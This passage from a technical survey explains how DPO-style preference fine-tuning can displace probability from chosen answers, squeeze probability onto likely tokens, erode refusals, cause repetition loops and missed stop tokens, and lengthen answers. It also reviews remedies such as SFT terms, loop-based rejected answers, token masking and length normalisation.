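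Training a model to prefer one refusal over another lowered the probability of refusals in general, much as training to prefer "No" over "Never" had raised the probability of "Yes" in the one-token case. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two non-refusals, the refusal rate fell as it had on the full dataset.

They then compared three remedies. The first added an SFT loss term on the chosen responses. The second replaced the pairs with human-labelled pairs of answers from other models, each containing one refusal and one non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability, in nats per answer.

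| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Both the SFT term and filtering prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more. But the chosen responses gained probability with the SFT term and still lost a lot of it with filtering. Filtering evidently changed where the probability went, making refusals more likely as a group even though the particular refusals in the data became less likely. A developer who watched only the chosen responses' log-probability would have picked the less effective remedy.

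Razin and colleagues used a harsh setting, with the highest learning rate that kept training stable, 50 times the rate in their 512-pair tests. Filtering kept only 5% of about 370 training pairs. That is about 18 pairs, less than a single batch, so the filtered models received far fewer updates. The researchers did not train on a random 5%, which would have separated the benefit of better pairs from that of less training. Less training is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, since the probability of Gemma's chosen responses fell nearly as far with filtering as without it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals dropped again when more were kept.

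Complying with a harmful request is a failure of content rather than degenerate output, because the text is fluent. Ren and Sutherland predict that probability gathers on tokens that were already likely, so their explanation is more relevant to loops and other failures of form.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland begin with the downward push on a rejected response, leaving the chosen one aside. They analyse a simplified model that picks one token and in which training adjusts only the last layer. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$, and let $y$ be the rejected token. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_y$ changes the logits by

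$$\delta_i = \eta\, p_i \;\;(i \neq y), \qquad \delta_y = \eta\,(p_y - 1)$$

and the new probabilities are

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\delta_j}}$$

The rejected token's logit goes down and every other logit goes up in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase. The softmax then rescales the probabilities to add to one, and a token whose logit rose too little loses probability.

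Take five tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and a step of size one.

| Token | Before | After pushing down E | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.696 | 0.454 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.363 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

When the step pushes down A, the most likely token, all the others gain probability, but when it pushes down E, the least likely, only A does. E started with a probability of 0.01, yet A's rises by 0.096. About 92% of that increase comes from B, C and D, which the step didn't target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

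For small steps there is an exact rule. A token $i$ other than the rejected one gains only if

$$p_i + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2$$

The right-hand side is 0.434 here. If E is the rejected token, another token gains only if its probability is above 0.424, and only A's is. If A is the rejected token, $p_y$ alone is 0.60, which is already above 0.434, so every other token gains. The squeeze is therefore worst when the rejected token is improbable and the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens, which is common in pretrained models.

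Repeating the step makes the imbalance worse. After three steps against E, A has a probability of 0.89 and E about 0.0001. The third step takes less than 0.0005 from E but adds 0.09 to A. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same problem in DPO, where pushing down an already very improbable response teaches the model little about the preference but still redistributes probability elsewhere. The paper reproduces the effect in ordinary logistic regression, so the cause isn't specific to language models.

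DPO's fading weight protects only partially, because it depends on the margin relative to the reference model. That margin is zero for every pair at the start of training, so a rejected response that the model would almost never write gets the same weight as a likely one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds the squeeze in pairs that the model already separates easily, and argues that the fading weight often fails to suppress their gradient. The proportional boost also appears in reinforcement learning, where *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives it for tokens in penalised answers.

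### What happens when the chosen response pushes back

DPO also pushes up the chosen response, and in the simplified model this cancels the squeeze. If C is the chosen token and E the rejected one, the boosts proportional to $p_i$ disappear, so C's logit rises by one, E's falls by one, and the others don't change. C's probability then rises from 0.10 to 0.23, while A's falls from 0.60 to 0.51.

Razin and colleagues object that under Ren and Sutherland's own assumptions the chosen token can never lose probability, so the squeezing effect can't fully explain likelihood displacement. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends the earlier paper, Ren accepts that the effect cancels in a single paired step on one token but argues that it returns in longer answers. If the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the model predicts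 the first token of both from the same prompt, and there the pushes cancel. After that the texts differ, so the model predicts their tokens from different contexts and the cancellation weakens with each token.

Ren tested this with a small model that predicts each token from the one before it, using a 16-token vocabulary and frozen random features. The chosen and rejected sequences were random strings of equal length. Training on the chosen strings alone flattened the model's predictions. Pushing the chosen strings up and the rejected strings down with equal strength made the predictions more peaked, with probability in each context gathering on the tokens that were already most likely.

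This shows that squeezing can build up over a sequence even when every downward push is paired with an upward one. It doesn't contradict the proof, which covers one prompt and one token. However, random strings favour the argument, since two real answers to the same prompt share many words and contexts.

### Which answers lost and which gained

Ren also studied the effect in real language models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He trained them on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, he tracked the log-probability of 14 kinds of answer, including the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of them, answers to other prompts, unrelated sentences and scrambled words.

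During SFT on the chosen responses, the probability of these responses rose steadily. The probability of their rephrasings rose at first and later fell, while that of scrambled text fell throughout. The chosen response to a different training prompt also kept becoming more likely, although it didn't answer the question. Ren suggests that this may contribute to some hallucinations.

When DPO followed ten epochs of SFT, however, prolonged training made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely. The probabilities of most other tracked answers fell much faster than they had during SFT at the same learning rate. The drop was especially clear for scrambled text, which appeared nowhere in the training data and resembled neither answer in the pair, so something was lowering the probability of text in general.

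To find where the lost probability went, Ren built another sequence by taking the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response, given the response's preceding words. The probability of this sequence rose consistently during DPO, as did that of a similar sequence built on random text. The model was therefore putting more probability on its most likely next token, even in contexts unrelated to the training pairs.

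Ren attributes the chosen response's decline mainly to the rejected responses of all the other prompts. Each has a weak effect on any one answer, but there are thousands of them, and they become more harmful as training makes them less likely. He tested this by training the model on both responses during SFT, so that the rejected ones would be more probable when DPO began. The other tracked answers then declined more slowly, and the string of top tokens lost probability sharply at the start of DPO. This is better evidence than the tracking alone, because changing the supposed cause changed the result in the predicted direction.

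### From likely tokens to degenerate text

Entropy is a common measure of how sharp a model's predictions are. It is high when many tokens have a fair chance and zero when one token is certain. Researchers call a large fall in entropy "entropy collapse". In the five-token example, entropy starts at 1.06 nats. Pushing down the least likely token lowers it to 0.87, and pushing down the most likely one raises it to 1.18. So whether entropy rises or falls depends on which answers the training pushes down.

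Lower entropy can be harmful even if it only adds probability to text that was already likely, because a language model's single most likely text, its mode, can be very different from the text it usually writes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending its answer at once, and its most likely full answer is 100 tokens long, with a probability of 0.9 for each token, or about 1 in 38,000 overall. The empty answer is then about 38 times as likely as that full answer, even though 999 answers in 1,000 are not empty, because the many possible full answers split the remaining probability between them.

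Loops can become the mode in a similar way. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 6 in $10^{23}$, so it will almost certainly never occur. If the bias rises to 99%, the same sequence occurs in 37% of attempts. Sharpening every step has made the mode a common result. Language differs from coin tosses because each token changes the odds of the next, but a model that repeats its most likely phrase can get stuck for the same reason.

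Ren argues that repetition can get worse as the string of top tokens gains probability, because the model is more likely to get stuck on frequent tokens and phrases. He prints two looping answers, one of which repeatedly thanks the user. Both the standard DPO model and the one with the modified SFT stage produced degenerate answers. He reports that the modification reduced them "to some extent" but gives no count.

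The claim that squeezing causes degenerate text is therefore an inference. Ren measured that the top tokens gained probability while the model was reading a fixed answer. He notes that the string formed by those tokens need not be fluent or grammatical, and that it differs from what the model would write if it always picked its own top token. Nobody in these experiments varied the strength of the squeeze and counted the resulting loops.

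### Similar pairs or improbable rejections

In both explanations, the downward push on the rejected response does the damage. Razin and colleagues argue that the push also lowers the probability of the chosen response because the two responses have similar internal representations. Ren and Sutherland argue that it lowers the probability of almost everything because the rejected response was already improbable. Both effects could operate in the same training run, and each explains results that the other doesn't.

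The one-token experiments support similarity. With a single prompt there are no other rejected responses to accumulate, and with a single token the squeeze cancels, yet the chosen token still lost probability. The refusal experiment also supports similarity, because the models had written the rejected answers themselves, so these were not improbable at the start, although they became so during training. Squeezing, however, predicts the decline of scrambled text and the sharper predictions in random contexts, both of which similarity within pairs explains poorly.

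It is harder to tell which account explains Yan and colleagues' experiments with Baichuan2. The chosen response lost probability only in the fully on-policy runs. This fits the similarity account better, because two samples from the same model tend to be alike and neither is improbable. But those runs also gave the best mathematics scores, as one would expect if squeezing damages a model's general abilities.

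The difference affects developers' choice of data. To avoid squeezing, they would sample the rejected responses from the model being trained, so that those responses are already likely when training starts. But if the model nearly always refuses, two samples will usually both be refusals, and such pairs undid the safety training. Under both accounts, the safest pairs have a rejected response that the model could plausibly have written and that differs clearly from the chosen one.

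Neither account predicts which text will appear in a long free answer. For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how the probability of any given response will change, but it contains coefficients whose signs they can't predict in general, and they leave open where the probability goes. Ren and Sutherland's rule identifies the token that gains at one position, given the text before it. Once the model writes a token that isn't in the chosen response, the training pairs may not cover the resulting context, and small differences in probability can lead to a good answer, a wrong one or a loop.

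## Repetition, missing stops and self-dialogue

A loop keeps going because each repeat makes the next one more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured this by putting copies of a sentence into a model's context and recording the probability of each token in the next copy. The probability rose almost steadily with the number of copies, as it did in loops the model had written itself. Such loops are harder to measure, because a model doesn't always get stuck and real loops often contain small changes.

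*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that repetition reinforces itself in every model it tested. Repeating a sentence ten times made it much more probable, and a single repeated token was enough to start the process. Sentences that are improbable at first, such as strings of random tokens, reinforce themselves less, so a stock phrase is more likely to turn into a loop than an unusual one.

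Loops are so hard to leave because the probability of repeating again rises with each repeat. If a model had a 50% chance of leaving a loop after each repeat, fewer than one loop in a thousand would last for ten more repeats. If the chance of leaving instead halved each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, about 29% of loops would never end.

Loops also depend on decoding, the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a loop can't end once the repeat is the top choice at every position. Random sampling sometimes picks another token, which can end the loop. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found strong self-reinforcement under greedy decoding and less under sampling.

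Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, describe a model that explains banking software. With greedy decoding, the model got stuck repeating itself in 17 of 22 runs. In some, it wrote the code for a flowchart and then repeated the closing command "endif" until it reached the output limit. Runs that normally took 28 minutes lasted up to 160.

Wang, Zou and Min then tried beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and compares their total probabilities. With five candidates, none of 20 runs looped when the search ended as soon as it had five complete texts. Without this stopping rule, 6 of 10 runs still looped. Decoding can therefore hide a model's tendency to loop, so a fair test of preference fine-tuning must use the same decoding method before and after the fine-tuning.

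### How preference fine-tuning could start a loop

Models can loop before any preference fine-tuning. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 base and chat models and selected the 20 to 61 internal units in each that were most closely associated with repetition. Amplifying the activity associated with these units increased repetition in every model. Preference fine-tuning can therefore increase looping by triggering an existing mechanism more often, without creating a new one.

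The squeezing effect could cause loops by making common phrases more probable, because common phrases reinforce themselves most. There is little direct evidence for this, though, since Ren didn't count loops.

Ren asked AI judges to compare the standard model with one whose SFT stage had included the rejected responses. Before DPO, ChatGPT and Claude each preferred the modified model in 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred it in 69% and Claude in 60%. But the judges assessed which answer was more helpful, so these results don't establish that squeezing causes loops.

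### Using loops as rejected answers

Preference fine-tuning can also remove loops, if the rejected answers contain them. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, searched an archive of their own models' answers for repeated passages and for "cycles", in which a model repeats itself until its context is full. They paired the faulty answers with clean answers to the same prompts, giving about 40,000 pairs. They dropped any pair containing an answer less probable, per token, than 95% of what the model writes itself. This left about 7,000 pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6,000 for a 29-billion-parameter model.

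Wang, Zou and Min constructed their rejected answers artificially. For prompts similar to those that had caused loops, they paired a correct answer with versions that repeated a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes a third design, for a small reasoning model. After SFT, the model generated six answers to each prompt, and an AI judge scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response. If any answer looped, a looping answer became the rejected response regardless of its score; otherwise, the lowest-scoring answer did.

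The table shows the share of test answers with each fault before and after DPO or, for Liquid AI, the preference training stage.

| Source and fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kutalev and Markoff, 7B: cycles | 2.19% | 0.42% |
| Same model: repeated passages | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| Kutalev and Markoff, 29B: cycles | 9.41% | 2.42% |
| Same model: repeated passages | 20.43% | 8.71% |
| Wang, Zou and Min: repeated business rules | 13–30% | 0% |
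| Same study: repeated method names | 60% | 2% |
| Same study: repeated flowchart commands | 45% | 0% |
| Liquid AI, 1.2B: loops | 14.98% | 4.32% |

The figures from Wang, Zou and Min have the weakest support, although they look the most impressive. The three researchers tested only 25 to 30 cases of each fault. Their 2% figure can't be a simple count from one pass, because 2% of 25 cases is half a case. Results also varied between runs. Without any remedy, the business-rule test produced 4 loops in 30 cases the first time and 9 in 30 the second. Kutalev and Markoff chose prompts on which their models tended to loop, so their percentages overstate how often users would see the fault. The reduction is still large in both models.

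Liquid AI's model looped in 15.74% of answers before SFT, so preference training was repairing an existing fault. A later stage of reinforcement learning, with a penalty for repeated phrases, reduced the rate to 0.36%.

The formula behind the squeezing effect may explain why a loop makes a good rejected answer. In an established loop, the repeated token is the most likely one at its position, so training to lower its probability should spread probability over the alternatives instead of concentrating it.

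The push on each repeated token is weak, however, because the formula lowers a rejected token's logit in proportion to one minus the token's probability. A repeated token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while a token with probability 0.2 where the loop begins gets 0.8. But over a loop of 500 tokens, pushes of 0.01 add up to 5, so most of the training signal can come from text that matters only once the model is already stuck.

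Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* instead finds the token that begins a loop and trains the model to prefer coherent alternatives at that position, leaving most other predictions unchanged. On difficult mathematics and coding prompts, the method cut the rate of looping from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model. The model's scores on the company's evaluations also improved, which the company attributes to the reduction in looping.

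### When training against loops fails

Marking loops as rejected doesn't always stop them. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that its developers converted to read and write single bytes. They generated 61,600 answers and classed as bad the 11.9% that repeated themselves or hit the output limit. They then ran DPO, scaled for answer length, on 4,460 pairs with the most repetitive bad answers as the rejected responses.

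The share of bad answers fell to 7.7%, but the model's accuracy on 300 school-level mathematics problems also fell, from 97.7% to 80.7%. The average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens. Accuracy recovered when the developers first fine-tuned the model on its own clean answers and then ran DPO. Further attempts to reduce repetition eliminated the model's reasoning text.

A smaller run, with 218 pairs and 28 training steps, made repetition worse. Afterwards, the model ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in only 37.5% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the model didn't learn the preference, the run is weak evidence about what happens when a model does learn to rank loops lower.

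Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by training Llama-3.1-8B towards repetition and away from it, using SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. To train away from repetition, they used normal answers as the targets in SFT and as the preferred answers over repetitive ones in DPO. To train towards it, they swapped the normal and repetitive answers. They then measured the probability that each model gave to existing repetitive text, and how repetitive the model's own output was, calculated as the share of three-character strings that had already appeared in the same text.

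| Training | Direction | Probability of repetitive text | Repetition in model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | towards | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SFT | away | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| DPO | towards | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| DPO | away | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| SFT, then DPO | towards | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| SFT, then DPO | away | 0.60 | 0.57 |

SFT moved the model's writing in the intended direction, and DPO alone made little difference. In the last row, DPO against repetition, applied after SFT on normal answers, cut the probability of repetitive text from 0.92 to 0.60, but repetition in the model's own writing rose from 0.37 to 0.57. A developer who checked only the probabilities of fixed answers would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

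Squeezing doesn't obviously explain this rise, because the repetitive text was still highly probable when DPO began. Some of the rise may come from longer answers rather than looping, because longer texts reuse more three-character strings, which raises the measure.

The DPO runs were also short, lasting 60 steps and using about 1% of the available pairs, and their learning rate was one-twentieth of that for SFT. The smaller internal change after DPO could simply reflect less training, which also weakens the paper's broader claim that DPO mostly reuses a model's existing looping mechanism while SFT rewrites it.

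The most important factor seems to be whether the preference pairs contain loops like the model's own. Ordinary pairs usually contain two normal answers, so training on them doesn't directly discourage loops, and squeezing may make loops more likely. Kutalev and Markoff, Wang, Zou and Min, and Liquid AI all reduced loops by using pairs in which the rejected answer looped.

The source of the chosen answers may also matter. Kutalev and Markoff and Liquid AI used answers from their own models, while Wang, Yang and colleagues used normal answers that a much larger model had rewritten. *One Byte, One Token* got its best results after first making clean answers more probable. But none of these experiments changed only the source of the chosen answers, so its effect is plausible but not established.

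### How a chat model ends its answer

A chat model reads a conversation as one string of tokens. A chat template marks where each turn begins and ends. In a typical template, a turn starts with a header, which is the role ("user" or "assistant") between two special tokens. The message comes next, followed by the end-of-turn token.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. The program gives the model a user header, the question, an end-of-turn token and an assistant header. The model then writes "Paris", a full stop and an end-of-turn token. The program detects this last token, stops the model and shows the user the answer without the special tokens.

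The program running the model has to stop generation at the end-of-turn token, because the model cannot stop itself. If the program ignores that token, the model predicts what comes next in the conversation. In chat data, a user header usually follows an assistant's turn, so the model is likely to write one, followed by a plausible question, another end-of-turn token, an assistant header and an answer. Each token is a reasonable prediction, even though the result looks bizarre to the user.

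A different fault occurs when the model finishes its answer but doesn't produce the end-of-turn token at all, so its turn continues. It may then ramble, or start a self-dialogue by writing the user's next question as ordinary text. It may also repeat its last sentence, and self-reinforcement can turn that repetition into a loop.

### Opposing pushes on the same token

Preference fine-tuning could disrupt stopping because both answers in a pair normally end with the same end-of-turn token. DPO raises that token's probability after the chosen answer and lowers it after the rejected one. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 team reported that its models sometimes repeated the ends of their answers or stopped abruptly when header and end-of-turn tokens counted towards the DPO loss. The team hypothesized that the loss was pushing the probabilities of these shared tokens in opposite directions, and masked the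 tokens by leaving them out of the loss for both answers.

Preference training raises a token's probability in the preferred answer and lowers it in the rejected one. These effects cancel only where the same text precedes the token in both answers. This is true of an assistant header right after the prompt, but not of the end-of-turn token, which follows two different texts.

The one-step formula, in which each push is one minus the token's current probability, shows how the conflict could produce both symptoms. Suppose the model gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 0.99 after the chosen response and 0.60 after the rejected one. The upward push is then 0.01 and the downward push is 0.40. If the model represents the ends of the two answers similarly, it becomes less likely to stop. If the two probabilities are reversed, it becomes more likely to stop, perhaps in the middle of an answer.

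Later open models adopted the same remedy. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes masking the end-of-turn tokens of both answers to make DPO more stable. It cites Llama 3 and gives the same explanation. But TeleChat's developers also added an SFT term to the loss, so we can't attribute the stable training to masking alone.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, uses masking for the opposite purpose, to correct badly formatted answers without damaging the models' reasoning. The developers built pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting, then masked everything except the formatting, which reduced formatting errors. Format tokens can therefore be useful in a preference loss if the chosen and rejected answers differ in format, but a stop token that is correct in both answers gives no information about which format is better.

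Masking too many tokens can also make answers repetitive. Lai and colleagues, whose therapist model repeated questions to autistic children, developed a version of DPO that weights the tokens two answers share separately from those that differ. With this method, 92.3% of the model's answers avoided going along with the child's mistake. When they set the weight of all shared tokens to zero, the figure dropped to 87.9%, and the answers became longer and more repetitive. They conclude that the shared tokens anchor the model's answers. Because they had built their pairs by changing as few words as possible, this masking removed most of each answer from the loss, a much larger change than removing a few special tokens.

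Masking the stop token prevents the loss from acting on that token directly, but training still changes the parameters that the model uses to predict it. *SimpleOPD* (2026), for example, used distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities. During training, the student's answers kept getting longer, and many lacked an end-of-turn token. Masking this token and the one that ends the model's reasoning made training more stable at first, but later the share of answers that hit the length limit rose sharply again. This training used no preference pairs, so conflicting pushes from a chosen and a rejected answer can't have caused the missing stops.

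### Telling a training fault from a setup fault

Self-dialogue that appears after preference fine-tuning may have a cause other than the tuning. A wrong template, a missing stop setting or badly prepared training data can produce the same visible text. Inspecting the raw output, including special tokens, helps to distinguish these causes.

| Possible cause | What the raw output looks like | How to check |
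|---|---|---|
| Missing stop setting | The end-of-turn token appears, followed by a user header | Make the program halt on that token |
| Wrong template | The model omits the expected end-of-turn token or writes one from another format | Use the exact template from SFT |
| Truncated training answers | Short answers stop properly, but long ones run on | Count training answers without an end-of-turn token |
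| Preference fine-tuning | Stops become rarer after tuning, with the same template and settings | Run the same prompts on the reference model |

The first fault can stay hidden if the program removes special tokens before anyone reads the text. Tuning can also appear to cause a fault it only exposed. For example, if a developer changes the template between SFT and DPO, the tuned model has to stop in a format it has hardly seen. A single printed answer, such as the self-dialogue from Liao's Phi-3.5 model, isn't enough to tell which of these causes was responsible.

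Developers who use loops as rejected answers need to handle truncation carefully. *One Byte, One Token* switched off the program's guard against repetition while collecting answers, so that loops would appear in full and answers cut short by the guard wouldn't enter the training data. A looping answer that reaches the output limit has no end-of-turn token. Only the chosen response in the pair then contains the token, so DPO raises its probability. But if the training code adds an end-of-turn token to every answer, DPO also lowers the probability that the model stops once it has started looping.

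## Why answers grow longer

Preference fine-tuning can lengthen answers even when the model stops properly, for two likely reasons. People and AI judges often prefer longer answers, so any method that trains on their judgments can teach the model to treat length as a sign of quality. The second reason is DPO's loss, which sums log-probabilities over all of an answer's tokens and so gives a longer answer more places to gain or lose margin.

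### Judges who prefer longer answers

*Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, describes two ways preference data can come to favour longer answers. The developers labelled some pairs with an AI judge, which tended to pick the longer answer. For other pairs, they used no judge and took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, which usually wrote less. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the others.

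Larger models don't always write more, though. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined preference pairs built from the responses of stronger and weaker models. With Qwen and Gemma models, length was a shortcut for telling the chosen response from the rejected one. With OLMo 2 models, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote a longer answer than the 1-billion-parameter model in only 44% of pairs.

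Reward models also differ in whether they favor longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often they scored a correct solution to a school-level mathematics problem above an incorrect one. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller type of language model, did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it was concise. Four reward models built on Llama and Qwen did better when the correct solution was concise. The largest gap was 81% for concise solutions against 56% for verbose ones. Training against a recent reward model therefore won't necessarily lengthen answers, at least in mathematics.

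A preference for length also distorts evaluation. AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, now reports a length-controlled win rate. This estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long, by fitting a regression to the judge's choices with the difference in length as one input and then removing that term. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correction brought AlpacaEval closer to the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers.

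Correcting scores for answer length can change which training data looks best. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on pairs labelled by GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on pairs labelled by model size. The model with the longer answers scored poorly on AlpacaEval 2, probably because of the length correction. But preference fine-tuning can bring gains that remain after the correction. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's length-controlled win rate rose from 21.8% after SFT to 43.3% after DPO.

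### How the loss counts tokens

Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.02 nats. A 100-token answer gains 2 nats and a 300-token answer gains 6. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the margin widens by 4 nats and the loss falls, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. The DPO loss is 0.693 before training. The table shows the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ after this change, and after an equal drop in every token's log-probability.

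| Chosen response | Rejected response | Loss if every token gains 0.02 nats | Loss if every token loses 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 100 tokens | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 300 tokens | 100 tokens | 0.513 | 0.913 |
| 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 0.913 | 0.513 |

The sum therefore gives the model an easy way to exploit any length difference between the chosen and rejected responses, in either direction, rather than favouring long answers as such. Longer chosen responses can push the model towards length, because each token before the end of an answer also trains it to continue. Raising the probability of a 300-token answer, for example, trains the model to continue 299 times and to stop once.

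*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plotted the DPO loss of 1,000 pairs against the length gap between their answers. During training, the loss was high for pairs with a longer chosen answer and low for pairs with a shorter one. DPO gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, so it concentrated on raising the longer answers. The table's last column suggests that this happens because the longer answer's probability falls more when both answers become less probable, which gives the pair with the longer chosen answer about 1.5 times the weight of the reverse pair.

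*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO is sensitive to length. A modified loss designed to reduce this sensitivity shortened outputs by 10–40% and improved performance.

### Longer than the training answers

In the first study of this problem in DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on two public datasets of human judgments. In the dataset of conversations, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the dataset of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many were far outside the data's range of lengths. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers.

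Imitation alone can't explain the growth in length, because the chosen responses were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones. Park and colleagues looked for the cause in DPO's implied reward, $\beta\Delta$. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the tuned models' own answers. They conclude that the models exploit a link between reward and length that appears only outside the training data, much as models trained by reinforcement learning exploit errors in a separate reward model.

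But some of that correlation would appear in any tuned model. For text that the model writes, the average log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the sum over tokens tends to grow with length. The experiment shows that DPO can greatly amplify a small length difference, but it doesn't separate the effect of the judgments from the effect of summing over tokens.

A newer experiment comes closer to separating them. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained models on 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators and again found that DPO lengthened answers. They then added a term to the loss that estimates how strongly the annotators favour an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. This removed about half of the lengthening in models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

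The remaining half might come from the token sum, or from a bias towards slightly longer answers, which the 1.5 threshold misses. In a second dataset, Ferrara and colleagues planted a bias towards certain names in each answer's signature, and the same method removed 81–95% of its effect. This suggests that length has causes beyond the annotators' bias, but the comparison isn't fair, because the annotators in the second dataset were simulated and voted exactly as the method assumes.

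In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a Llama model to answer questions about stories from memory. Their pairs had the opposite length difference, with the rejected response longer in at least 98% of them, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 on average. DPO shortened the model's average answer from 28 words to 15, as both explanations predict.

SamPO is a variant of DPO that computes the margin from equal numbers of tokens. If one answer has 100 tokens and the other 300, SamPO uses all 100 from the shorter answer and a random 100 from the longer one. This removes the longer answer's extra influence on the margin, but in one test the model's answers still shrank to two words. Balancing the token count evidently doesn't stop a model from learning a length difference in the data.

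When Yamamoto and Kawahara doubled the learning rate for standard DPO, the average answer grew to 223 words. The training pairs favoured short answers, so the model can't have learned to write longer ones from them. Only 64% of its answers followed the required format, compared with 97% at the lower rate, so the growth looks like a breakdown in the model's output.

### Length penalties, division and balanced data

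Park and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\alpha$ sets the price of each token. The derivation that leads to DPO then gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The plus sign lowers the loss when the chosen response is longer, which gives the pair less influence on training. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.12 if its chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.88 if it is 200 tokens shorter. Without the penalty, both would start at 0.5.

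The penalty kept average lengths close to those of the SFT model. Park and colleagues also compared models that wrote equally long answers, some because of the penalty and others because of a larger $\beta$. On the conversation data, the penalised models' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was nearly 20% higher. During training, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass over the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The penalised model kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long as standard DPO's.

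The correction by Ferrara and colleagues has a similar form but replaces the penalty term with $\theta(\delta_w - \delta_l)$. The variable $\delta$ is 1 for an answer that counts as long and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the annotators' bias, which is estimated during training rather than chosen by the developer.

A different approach is to divide by length. *SimPO* (2024) drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token. As *MDPO* (2025) sets it out, the loss amounts to

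$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\bar{\ell}_w - \bar{\ell}_l) - \gamma\big)$$

where $\bar{\ell}_w$ and $\bar{\ell}_l$ are these averages for the chosen and rejected responses, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should win. In the example above, a gain of 0.02 nats on every token changes both averages equally, so the margin doesn't move. Of all the design choices that the SimPO paper tested, removing the division did the most harm. The implied reward then rose strongly with length, and the model learned little from pairs with a shorter chosen response.

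Developers can also keep the reference model and divide each answer's log-ratio by its length:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right)\right)$$

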